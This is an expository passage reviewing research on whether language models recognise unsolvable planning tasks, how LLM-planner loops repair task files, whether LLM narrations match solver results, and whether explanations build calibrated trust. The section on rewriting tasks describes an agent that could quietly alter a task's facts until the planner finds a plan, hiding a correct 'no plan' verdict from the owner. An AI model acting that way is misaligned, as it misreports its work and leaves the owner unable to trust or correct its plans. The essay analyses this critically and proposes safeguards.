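| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 10 | 3 |

Of the 22 offline successes, 13 came from a single task, in which a two-handed robot has to carry balls. At the start neither hand is free and neither holds a ball, so the robot can never pick anything up. The models recognised this in 13 of 24 attempts, but on the other nine tasks they succeeded in only 9 of 216 attempts, or about 4%. In the easy task, a single precondition can never be met, whereas in the Keys task a model would have to follow a chain from one door to the other and back.

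In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, a model made the opposite mistake only once, when it answered that no plan existed. A user could therefore take such an answer seriously, but could conclude very little from getting a plan. A validator would reject any plan for an impossible task, but it would also reject many plans for solvable ones. Depending on the prompt, 46% to 64% of the offline plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold. A rejected plan therefore doesn't show whether the task is impossible or the model planned badly.

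Online, about nine in ten missed cases ended with the agent trying an impossible action. Agents inspected the current state before only 7% of their actions. In one design, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before the agent took it, and these agents recognised none of the unsolvable tasks.

### Results on stronger models

The four models in this test were far from the strongest of late 2026. The two GPT-4o versions date from the summer of 2024. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models that don't reason at length before answering, because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for such models. They mention an earlier result in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, recognised 27% of unsolvable block-stacking tasks.

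Newer models are much better at finding plans, but this is a different skill from recognising that no plan exists. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa 2025, first released in November) found that GPT-5 performed about as well as leading planners on new competition-style tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed competitive with the best planners even when the names of objects and actions carried no meaning.

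The best evidence on that skill comes from mazes. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) showed models pictures of mazes, some with no route to the treasure. In one group of 14 mazes without routes, GPT-5.5 got all 14 right when it could reason first, but only 2 when it couldn't. GPT-5.4 claimed there was a route in 25 of 28 such mazes without reasoning, and in 6 with it. So the low figures in the October test probably have a lot to do with which models were tested.

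Mazes are an easy kind of planning task, though. Only the traveller's position changes, so a maze of 13 by 13 squares has at most 169 states. The models whose reasoning was visible copied the maze into a grid of text and tried paths one after another, which is feasible with so few states. The same method isn't feasible for the Keys task with twenty lamps unless the model ignores the lamps, which don't matter.

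GPT-5.5 ran into this limit on mazes of 20 by 20 squares. It correctly identified all three that had no route, but it answered "unreachable" for one maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Rodríguez Salgado attributes such failures to the limit on how much text the model can produce. When the search gets too long, the model may default to "unreachable", which is the same mistake as treating a planner's timeout as proof that no plan exists.

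In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two answers. They want a model to call a problem unsolvable only if it is, and to say when a solvable problem is beyond its abilities. Their tests cover puzzles and competition mathematics, with contradictions added to some problems. The table gives the share of unsolvable problems that three strong models of late 2025 recognised.

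| Unsolvable problems | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1, low effort | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mazes | 98% | 94% | 91% |
| Hitori, a number puzzle | 86% | 12% | 100% |
| Contradictory mathematics problems | 40.3% | 42.5% | 21.2% |

A model's success rate at recognising unsolvable tasks is meaningful only alongside its results on solvable tasks of the same kind. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, recognised 86% of the easy mazes that had no route but solved none of the easy mazes that had one, so it probably couldn't tell the two apart.

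The experiments also suggest where the reluctance to report impossibility may come from. Peng and colleagues trained small models with a reward of 1 for a correct solution, 1 for correctly identifying an unsolvable problem, and −0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. Admitting that a problem was too hard earned

λ(τ − β),

where β is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeeded, τ is a target that rises during training, and λ is a weight. The admission therefore pays only on problems that the model usually fails. With this training, Qwen3-4B went from recognising 39% of unsolvable problems to 88%, and it also solved more of the solvable ones.

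When the training kept the penalty but left out all unsolvable problems, the smaller model's detection rate fell from 69% to 4%. The model had learned that "unsolvable" was never the right answer. Bäckström and colleagues similarly criticized planning competitions for using only solvable tasks.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models using software tools notice explicit contradictions in their instructions far more often than they notice missing information that they need, which they tend to make up. GPT-5 was the most robust model tested, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when a tool it needed was removed. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often carry on without an ability the task requires, and that no model was best at both completing tasks and recognising infeasible ones. GPT-5.5 was among the better models at recognising infeasible tasks.

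The Keys task has no explicit contradiction and no missing information. No published test seems to have evaluated the strongest models of late 2026 on a large set of such tasks, with certificates proving which ones have no plan.

### Why recognition matters for explanation

If a language model doesn't recognize that a problem has no solution, it won't explain why. It will instead give the owner a plan for getting into room 1, and explain that plan if asked.

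Suppose instead that a planner has established that no plan exists, and the owner asks the model why. The model might answer that door 1 is locked. This is true, but a locked door doesn't stop a robot that can fetch the key. The lock helps explain the failure only because no sequence of actions gets the robot key 1, which is another claim that something can't be reached. A model that is bad at judging such claims may well pick a true fact that has nothing to do with the failure, and the owner would find it just as convincing.

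This argument is indirect, because these tests scored whether models recognised an impossibility, not the reasons they gave for it. People who hear that a puzzle has no solution often find the reason quickly, and a model might too. A planner can test some of the reasons a model suggests. If a model suggests that the lock on door 2 is the reason, a user can unlock that door in the description and run the planner again. If there is still no plan, that lock isn't the whole reason.

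### Rewriting the task until it has a plan

In many systems, a language model writes the planning task and an ordinary planner solves it. When the planner finds no plan, the system often treats the failure as the model's mistake and prompts it to correct the file. That would have been the right response for DELTA's 18 household tasks that left out necessary facts.

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, built an agent that works this way. PDDL is the standard language for planning tasks. The agent starts from an ordinary description of the problem and can take up to 50 steps:

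1. It writes the planning files, and a program rejects edits with syntax errors.
2. It calls a planner, which has one minute to find a plan.
3. If the task is unsolvable, the agent learns how many facts and actions the planner could reach and whether the goal was among them. If the planner ran out of time, the agent learns that instead.
4. If there is a plan, a second language model compares it with the original description and points out anything that looks wrong.
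5. The agent edits the files and tries again, or decides that it has finished.

With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the agent produced working plans for 95 of 106 problems, compared with 79 when the same model wrote plans directly. But all of these problems had plans, so an agent could treat every report of "no plan" as a bug without lowering its score. The result therefore can't show what the agent would do with an impossible request.

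In the Keys task, the agent could edit the file so that key 1 starts in room 0. The planner would then find a plan, and a validator that used the edited file would approve it. The robot would go to pick up a key that isn't there. Göbelbecker and colleagues' method could find the same change, but it would present the change to the owner as an excuse, while the agent would treat it as a fact. The owner might never hear that the planner had correctly reported the task as impossible. In the example with the book and the baby on the stairs, the agent could make the task solvable by deleting the rule about the stairs.

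The fourth step offers some protection because it compares the plan with what the user asked for. When Laule and colleagues removed it, the number of problems ending in a plan that didn't work rose from 9 to 28. In all 28, the files were solvable but didn't match the problem. However, this protection depends on how well another language model makes the comparison. When Gemma 4 replaced DeepSeek, 31 of the 106 problems ended in a plan that didn't work, even with the check.

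Models may also fill in missing facts before any planner has reported a failure. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, studied agents that had to find a coin in a building whose layout they couldn't see. Some were told to write their assumptions about the layout directly into the planning file. The models treated statistics, such as one room lying west of another 83% of the time, almost as certainties. The agents that wrote in their assumptions needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model than agents that planned only from what they had observed, but they failed more often.

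Such guesses are reasonable when an agent is exploring a building. A planner that knows of no corridors will report that the coin can't be reached, so the agent has to assume something or go and look. If it guesses wrong, it finds out at the first blocked door. A wrong guess does more harm when nobody checks it before the robot acts, or when the rejected action is dangerous.

The older *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) gives the model a smaller role. The model receives an unsolvable task and a numbered list of changes to the starting state, and picks the most reasonable change. This makes good use of a language model, because formal methods can list possible changes but can't determine which make sense in a real house. However, the prompt requires the model to answer with only an option number, so it can't reply that the task should stay unsolvable.

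*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* describes each repair as both a technical fix and feedback to the person who wrote the planning model, but it is feedback only if that person sees it. A system could let the language model correct syntax and undeclared objects on its own, but require the owner's approval for any change to the goal, the starting state or what an action needs. It would keep the first report of "no plan" on record and require each later edit to be justified by something the user or a sensor had reported. Developers could test such a system by adding impossible requests and counting how many remain impossible after the repairs.

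### Putting a planner's result into words

In the second role, the language model helps explain results but doesn't decide whether a plan exists. Guilhem Fouilhé, Rebecca Eifler and colleagues built such a system, released in March 2026 and described in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. The system explains conflicts among a user's goals, using the minimal unsolvable subsets and minimal correction sets from Eifler's earlier work. Several copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, handle the language, and a conventional planning program does the computing.

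Suppose the parent's current plan includes the children's match but not dinner. A conversation would go through these steps:

1. A question suggester looks at the current plan and offers up to three questions as buttons. Fouilhé and colleagues added it because people in a pilot study had trouble thinking of questions.
2. The parent clicks on one or types their own, such as "How can I find time to cook dinner?"
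3. A question translator assigns the question to one of six types and identifies the goals it mentions. Here the type is "how" and the goal is cooking. The interface then shows the parent how it has understood the question.
4. The planning program computes the answer, which is the set {match}.
5. An explanation translator turns this into a sentence, such as "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

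The explanation translator receives the conflicts and the corrections, so it can answer a follow-up question without a new computation. Its instructions restrict it to this information. If the parent mentions a new wish, a goal translator can turn it into a temporal logic formula. Fouilhé and colleagues switched the goal translator off for their experiment so that everyone had the same goals.

The study's 131 participants, recruited through Prolific, had 15 minutes to plan a family's day. The task had 19 goals, each worth one to three points, with 224 conflicts among them. The best possible plan scored 27 points. Sixty-six people used the conversational system. The other 65 chose from fixed questions and received templated answers based on the same computed conflicts.

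| | Conversation | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached the best score | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not significant. Individual scores varied enough that the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. People rated the conversational answers significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier.

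They also asked half as many questions, partly because one question could cover a lot. A popular suggestion was to ask whether any other goals could be added, which made the program check every remaining goal. About 62% of the questions in this group came from the suggester. People in this group who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. More motivated people may have both asked more and scored higher, though it isn't obvious why that would happen in only one group.

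Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the typed or selected questions by hand and found that the question translator had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the nine errors were unnecessary requests for clarification, or questions passed straight to the explanation translator when they needed a new computation. The second kind is more worrying, because the explanation translator may then answer a new question from old conflicts. The question translator's task is fairly narrow, since it picks from six question types and a list of known goals. Turning free text into logic is harder. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) cites a test in which a strong model formalised only 38 of 150 randomly chosen statements perfectly.

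### Does the sentence match the computation?

Nobody measured whether the final sentences were faithful to the computed conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues consider the correctness of a summarised explanation hard to measure and leave measuring it for later work. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* points out that systems that use a language model to report a solver's result usually assume the report is right. A proof checker can't catch errors in the report, because it checks the result before the model puts it into words.

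For goal conflicts, much of the checking could be done with simple operations on sets. Suppose the conflicts are {A, B} and {B, C}. A sentence about them can make three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Correct if | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| These goals are impossible together | The set contains a whole conflict | "A and C clash" |
| These goals are possible together | The set contains no whole conflict | "You can have both B and C" |
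| Dropping these goals is enough | The set includes a goal from every conflict | "Just drop A" |

A program that has the full list of conflicts can run all of these checks without a planner. It could also check a language model's summary of the conflicts. In the task with 74,613 conflicts, a language model might suggest that the robot can move any five balls but never six. The program could confirm this by checking that the conflicts are exactly the groups of six. The user would then have the short description that Eifler and colleagues' method couldn't find, without having to trust the language model.

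Two problems would remain. The first is that a sentence can be correct but leave out too much, as when it names only one of several conflicts. The second is that when there are 224 conflicts, no answer can mention them all, so it should at least make clear that there are others.

The model may also add a reason that it has no information to support, such as "You can't do both, because they're both in the evening." The explanation translator receives only the goals and which of them conflict, not the rules of the task or the times of the activities, so any reason it gave would be a guess, even if it happened to be right. Users often want to know why their goals conflict, and an answer with a reason sounds more helpful. To offer reasons, a system would have to compute them, for example by using the planner to check whether the conflict disappears when one activity moves to the morning.

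The claims also have to be extracted from the sentence, probably by another language model. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) proposes this kind of check for proofs, in which a program rebuilds the formal object from the explanation and compares it with the original. If the second model makes the same mistake as the first, or guesses what the text leaves out, the comparison may succeed even though the text is wrong. It therefore helps to show the second model only the text.

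Unsolvability certificates would allow a stricter test. Suppose a model explains the Keys task by listing the facts that can never become true, and a second model turns the list back into a formula. The certificate checker can then test the formula. A formula that passes proves that there is no plan, even if it differs from the planner's own certificate. If the explanation left out that the robot can never hold key 2, the formula would fail, because it would allow the robot to hold key 2 and unlock door 2 with it.

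The simplest safeguard is to have an ordinary program write the part that must be correct. In Fouilhé and colleagues' study, the template group read sentences generated directly from the computed conflicts, and their plans were about as good as the language model group's. An interface could show such a sentence first and the language model's version below it, so that a user who notices a difference knows which one to believe.

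## Whether explanation is a precondition for trust in autonomous agents

To explain why no plan exists, someone has to build a program that computes the explanation, and the user has to read it. Sreedharan and colleagues justify this effort at the start of their 2019 paper by calling explainable planning "widely accepted as a prerequisite" for autonomous agents to work successfully with people. In their introduction, they make the milder claim that the ability to explain a decision is one of the basic skills such an agent needs.

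Neither statement is a finding, because the papers' experiments measured how long explanations take to compute and which ones people choose, and no participant worked with an agent that explained nothing. The claim is also about working together, but most of the relevant experiments measure trust, and people can work with an agent they only partly trust.

### What the early programme asked for

Fox and colleagues set out the reasons for explainable planning in 2017, shortly after the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI. They named three needs: trust, interaction and transparency. Trust matters when doctors use a neural network for diagnosis, because they must be confident that it has a clear rationale. Interaction matters when a machine suggests something that its human partner would not do. Transparency matters when a system makes a wrong decision and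 someone has to find out why, partly for legal reasons. DARPA's programme was mainly about machine learning, but Fox and colleagues thought that planning was better placed to meet these needs, because a planner works from an explicit model and its programmers understand how it makes each choice.

They distinguished two reasons why a planner might be unable to use an action. The action may have an unmet precondition, which the validator VAL could already report. Or the action may be possible but leave the goal out of reach, which is as hard to explain as a task with no plan. For this second case they proposed building on methods that prove that no plan exists. One method uses a model checker to test whether the opposite of the goal always holds, which in the Keys task would be "the robot is never in room 1". Any counterexample is a plan, and if the property holds in every reachable state,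 there is no plan. For tasks with time limits, they suggested simple temporal networks, which record how far apart in time events may be and can show how one delay makes a plan fail.

Fox and colleagues wanted explanations partly for the sake of trust, but for cases where a planner finds no plan, they could only offer ways to prove that none exists.

### Four uses for an explanation

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) suggests asking what the recipient will do with an explanation. Someone whose request a planner has rejected might want to revise the request, find an error in the planner's model, decide whether to override the agent, or hold someone to account, and these uses require different information.

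A person needs to know why a request failed in order to revise it. Čyras and colleagues describe a telecommunications network in which software agents reroute traffic to prevent delays. If no route satisfies all the limits, the system could name the constraints that conflict and suggest loosening one, such as the maximum number of hops. An engineer who is told only "no solution" has to guess which limit to change. This is a strong argument for explanations, but it has little to do with trust, because even an engineer who trusts the system completely needs this information.

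A person needs to know which facts the planner's verdict depends on in order to find an error in its model. Deciding whether to override the agent requires evidence about whether this particular verdict is right, which can come from an explanation, the agent's past record, or a direct check, such as trying a door that is locked in the model.

Accountability matters after something has gone wrong. If the robot was supposed to take medicine to someone in room 1 and never did, the family might want to know whether to blame the person who locked the doors, the installer of the camera or the manufacturer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. People who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than people who received ordinary "why" explanations,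 although they didn't understand the car significantly better. However, the user doesn't need to see an explanation at the time, because an investigator can ask for one afterwards if the robot has kept the description it planned from.

Even if everyone trusted an agent, it would still need to help people revise their requests and assign blame. If explanation is a precondition for trust, it must be because people need explanations to find errors and decide when to override the agent.

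### Trust that matches what the agent can do

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people use machines such as autopilots. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust therefore differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. For example, an owner who distrusts a robot may still rely on it because nobody else is there to help.

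Trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Both can cause problems. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

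The right average level of trust isn't enough. An owner who believes a random 90% of the robot's verdicts is no better at spotting the wrong ones than someone who believes them all. Lee and See therefore also consider how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability, and whether it is specific to particular parts of the system. For example, an owner might trust the robot's planner but not its camera in a dark hallway. They advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

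A short calculation shows when greater trust helps. Suppose that an agent's verdicts are right with probability *a*, and that a new interface makes people accept an additional share *d* of them, whether they are right or wrong. Let *B* be the benefit of accepting a right verdict instead of rejecting it, and *C* the cost of accepting a wrong one. The average gain is

*d* [*aB* − (1 − *a*)*C*],

which is positive only if *a*/(1 − *a*) > *C*/*B*. If the agent is right nine times out of ten, greater trust helps as long as accepting a wrong verdict costs less than nine times what accepting a right one saves. For a robot that carries medicine, accepting a right "no plan" might save the owner a short walk to check the doors, while accepting a wrong one could leave a patient without treatment. Greater trust would then do harm even though the robot is usually right.

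If the planner's model contains a mistake that matters for the request, the planner will give the same wrong verdict each time it plans from that model. Then *a* is 0 for this request, and any increase in trust makes things worse.

### When door 1 is open

Suppose the robot's description of the Keys task is correct except that it lists door 1 as locked, when someone has unlocked it and left it open. The robot could drive into room 1, but its planner reports that no plan exists.

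If the robot says only "I can't get into room 1", an owner who can see the open door may suspect a mistake. But they can't be sure, since the doorway might be too narrow for the robot, and they can't tell what kind of mistake it would be. An owner in another room has no reason to suspect a mistake.

A valid proof doesn't reveal the error either, because the checker tests the proof only against the description. An owner who read the ten-fluent formula from earlier could find "door 1 is unlocked" among the facts that supposedly never become true, but an automatic checker is meant to spare people from reading the formula.

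Now suppose the robot says, "Both doors are locked. Key 1 is in room 2, and key 2 is in room 1." The owner looks at door 1, sees that it is open and tells the robot. With the corrected description, the planner finds a one-step plan.

This works because the explanation states the false fact in words the owner can check against the house. If the robot had instead answered that unlocking door 2 would let it in, the owner might have unlocked door 2 without looking at door 1. All four excuses in the circle, including this one, are correct for the task as described, but only one mentions the lock on door 1. To expose errors, a program should list all the facts in the obstacle, not just the one that is easiest to change.

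Fox and colleagues describe a request for explanation as an attempt to uncover knowledge that the system has and the questioner lacks. Here the owner has knowledge that the robot lacks, and the explanation is useful because it shows the owner which piece of it the robot needs.

The robot could also catch some of these errors itself. Fox and colleagues describe ROSPlan, a system that lists the facts on which a plan depends and notifies the planner if any of them changes. A robot could keep a similar list of the facts on which a refusal depends. If its camera later showed that door 1 was open, it could plan again without waiting for the owner to ask. This wouldn't help if the description left out a spare key, because the key wouldn't be on the list.

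### Trust in agents that explain their actions

Winikoff tested whether explanations raise trust in belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that choose actions from a tree of goals and alternative ways to achieve them. Winikoff's method explains an action by the agent's goals, beliefs and preferences among the options. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive explanation is only that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

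The experiment received 161 responses through Prolific. Winikoff removed 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. Each person saw only full explanations, only contrastive ones or none. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. In one pancake scenario, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation was that it had no mixer, while the full one added that it wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes.

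After each scenario, participants rated their trust and judged whether the system had done what it should. After the third scenario for each system, they also completed a longer trust questionnaire. The table gives the median questionnaire scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |

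(In another passage, the paper gives the two medians for full explanations the other way round.)

Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones for both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042). But trust with either kind did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none.

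Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce trust. Some readers may also have trusted the drone less because of a discrepancy in its full explanation. In two scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation mentioned a task to guide a first responder. The contrastive explanation left that task out.

All six scenarios were about why a system chose an action, rather than why it had no plan. People can often guess why a robot with a spatula uses it to flip a pancake, so an explanation adds little. An explanation may be more useful when a robot refuses a request, but this experiment didn't test that. The systems also acted sensibly throughout, so more trust was always appropriate and participants had no errors to catch.

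The wider literature shows a weak link between explanation and trust. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found an average correlation of 0.196, which suggests that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, which don't measure whether the systems deserved that trust.

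### Explanations for wrong answers

Researchers have to include wrong answers to learn whether explanations help people calibrate their trust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional language model. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

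| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(The wrong answers were so popular because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link.

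Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

When a planner's description of the house is mistaken, its explanation usually won't contain an inconsistency to warn the owner. The statement that both doors are locked and each key is behind the other door is consistent even if it doesn't match the house. The owner has to look at the door to find the mistake, much as Kim and colleagues' participants had to open a source.

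*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a preregistered experiment with 240 people. Participants judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice they overrode (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them).

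The share of correct decisions still rose by 2.9 percentage points. This fits the calculation above, because in this task a wrong decision in either direction counted the same and the advice was usually right. Greater trust therefore helped people on average, though it did not make them better at spotting errors. People trusted the system too little. They made 62% to 67% correct decisions, depending on the interface version, and could have reached 75% by always following the advice.

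The experiment also tested whether it helps to show how the system reached its advice. Some participants saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the final advice was equally reliable whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants nevertheless followed the advice more often when they saw the two assessments agree. Overall, showing the separate assessments reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%.

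If door 1 is open but is described to the planner as locked, the planner can produce an excuse, an unreachable subgoal and a certificate that all indicate that no plan exists. All three come from the same mistaken description, but an owner might take them for separate confirmations.

Some evidence is more favourable to explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports earlier research that treated checking an AI's answer as a trade-off between effort and benefit, and found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they are easy to understand. Mishra and colleagues likewise cite work suggesting that reliance depends on whether a person can verify a claim independently. These results fit the case of the open door, where the explanation tells the owner to look at the door, which takes a few seconds. Most people could not check an explanation based on the friction of a warehouse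 floor.

### Robots that fail or refuse

Experiments with robots are closer to the situation of an owner whose request has failed. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people each solve six puzzles with a physical robot. In three of the puzzles, the robot was set up to fail by freezing, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grasp one. After a failure, it either carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or apologised and named the problem.

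After misplaced pieces and failed grasps, people trusted the robot more if it admitted the failure than if it stayed silent. Naming the problem did not raise trust significantly more than a vague admission, even though the robot also tried to correct the mistake when it named the problem. When the robot froze, its response made no significant difference to trust. The participants could usually see what had gone wrong, so they may not have needed to be told the cause, but an owner can't see why a planner has found no plan.

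In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a computer game in which they fought fires with a robot that declined a request for help halfway through. The robot told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, it became available again after 30 seconds. The table shows the average trust in the robot that players reported when asked during the game, on a scale from 1 to 10.

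| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Stated reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered better among players who heard one, and the difference at the end was significant (p = 0.026). A longer questionnaire before and after the game gave weaker evidence that the reason helped. Trust fell by 6.4 points among players who heard "I'm busy" and by 5.8 among those who heard a reason. Only the 6.4-point drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are almost the same size.

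The players couldn't see the person the robot was helping, so they couldn't check the reason. A false reason might have restored their trust just as well. The experiment shows that an explanation can repair trust after a refusal, but not that it helps people tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that a robot's performance affected trust most, and that expressions after a failure only partly restored people's belief in its reliability. On information tasks, trust recovered better when the robot offered evidence, such as a photo of its workspace. A photo of door 1 would let an owner in another room see that it was open.

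### The case for trusting without explanations

People rely on many tools they can't explain, often with good reason. Lee and See point out that people depend on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study of logistics professionals whose trust in an imperfect AI planning system grew over time because they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them. Lee and See also report that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small, unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one. People may therefore need to predict what a system will do more than they need an explanation of it.

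A good record is less informative about refusals, though, because a wrong refusal is easier to miss than a bad plan. Suppose a planner has refused 100 requests, 10 of them wrongly, and the owner has noticed only two of the mistakes. The refusals will seem 98% reliable when they are really 90% reliable. To get a fair record, someone would have to check a sample of refusals against the house. Successful plans wouldn't show that the refusals are right, because an incomplete description of the house can cause many wrong refusals while most plans still work.

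Checked proofs give another reason to trust without understanding. Fox and colleagues concede that even entirely trustworthy algorithms, such as linear programming, can produce decisions that are hard to explain. A checked proof is better evidence than any explanation that the verdict follows from the description, since a person can easily miss a gap in an argument. A proof and an explanation work best together, because an owner who knows that a checker has confirmed the reasoning can concentrate on whether the listed facts are true.

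The most serious objection is that explanations can persuade people of falsehoods, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. An owner who would have gone to check after a bare refusal might not go after hearing a sensible explanation about locks and keys. The risk is greater if a language model writes the explanation, because it may add reasons that the planner never computed. This is a good argument against explanations meant only to reassure. It is weaker against explanations that tell people what to check, since sources reduced agreement with wrong answers in the same experiment, though even these explanations help only people who check.

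### Which version of the claim holds up

People can trust a system that does not explain itself. Winikoff's participants had about as much trust in systems that gave no reasons as in systems that did, and people come to trust imperfect tools through experience. An explanation also does not guarantee that a system deserves trust.

A narrower version is much more plausible. If a person may know something relevant that an agent doesn't, the agent should be able to state the facts its refusal depends on, in terms the person can check. Otherwise, the owner in the Keys task could correct the robot's mistake about door 1 only by luck. The argument for this version comes mainly from how planners work, because none of these experiments tested whether people notice when a false description has led a planner to refuse a request.

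This version doesn't require an explanation with every refusal. An owner who only wants to know whether to make other arrangements may be satisfied with a verdict from a reliable planner, as long as they can ask for the reasons. This version also applies only where someone can check the facts. If the owner is abroad and sees the house only through the robot's faulty camera, hearing that door 1 is locked won't help them catch the camera's error. A second camera would do more than a better explanation to help them judge how much to trust the robot.
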